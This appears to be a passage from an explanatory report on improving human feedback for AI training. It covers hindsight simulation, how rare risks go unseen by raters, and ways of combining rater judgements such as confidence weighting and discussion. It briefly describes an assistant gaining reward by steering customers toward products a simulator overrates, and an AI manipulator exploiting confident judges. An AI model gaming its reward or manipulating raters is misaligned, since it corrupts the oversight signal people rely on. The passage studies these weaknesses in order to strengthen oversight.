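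Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate. Its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer, so the assistant can't increase its reward by distorting the customer's expectations. But the assistant still influences what the customer buys, so if the simulator overrates a product, the assistant could get more reward by recommending it.

Hindsight could also hide rare risks. Suppose raters compare plans R and S after seeing one simulated outcome of each. R looks better 99% of the time, when it yields 10 and S yields 5, but in the other 1% R ends in disaster. R would look better just as often if the disaster meant a loss of 1,500 instead of 150, even though its average would then be −5.1. For the feedback to reflect the risk, raters would have to see many outcomes or score how bad each one is. The shopping study had no rare, severe outcome like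 this.

### Combining raters who share a bias

*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AISI's research agenda, asks whether developers could get better training signals by collecting and combining ratings differently. They might give more weight to confident ratings, or less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. They might also pool several people's ratings, let raters discuss a case first, or give them more time to reflect, which would mean collecting fewer ratings.

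Weighting by confidence works well when confidence tracks accuracy. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and says so, while two others are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A simple majority is right 79% of the time. Weighting each vote by the log-odds of being right lets the first rater decide, which raises accuracy to 90%. But suppose the first rater's confidence comes from a common misconception, and the rater is actually right 40% of the time. The same weighting then gives 40% accuracy, compared with 55% for the simple majority.

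Experiments on AI oversight give mixed evidence on weighting judges' votes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, weighted votes beat single judges. In the detective-story experiment, however, giving confident votes more weight would have helped the manipulator.

The evidence on reflection is less direct. Doing research made participants in Recchia and colleagues' study more confident in wrong answers, but the study didn't compare quick raters with slow ones. Judges in that study, the detective-story experiment and the COVID-19 debates all decided alone, so none of these experiments tested the effect of discussion. AISI cites evidence from other fields that discussion can make groups much more accurate.

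Discussion among raters could help with an error that most of them make but some can explain. Suppose each of five raters independently has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw. A majority notices it less than 1% of the time, but at least one rater notices it 41% of the time and can tell the others. This works only if the others accept the explanation, which is less likely when it contradicts something they already believe. If nobody in the group can see the flaw, discussion won't reveal it and may only make them more certain.

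None of these ways of combining judgements can supply a fact that every rater lacks. Reading arguments for both sides might supply it, if raters recognise the better argument, but Shapira and colleagues' penalty on agreement needs someone who already knows the fact. Hindsight can correct a mistaken belief that every rater holds, because whether a television has an 8K screen doesn't depend on what the raters think. But for many tasks, raters can't see the outcome in time. A flaw in a research paper, for example, may stay hidden for years.
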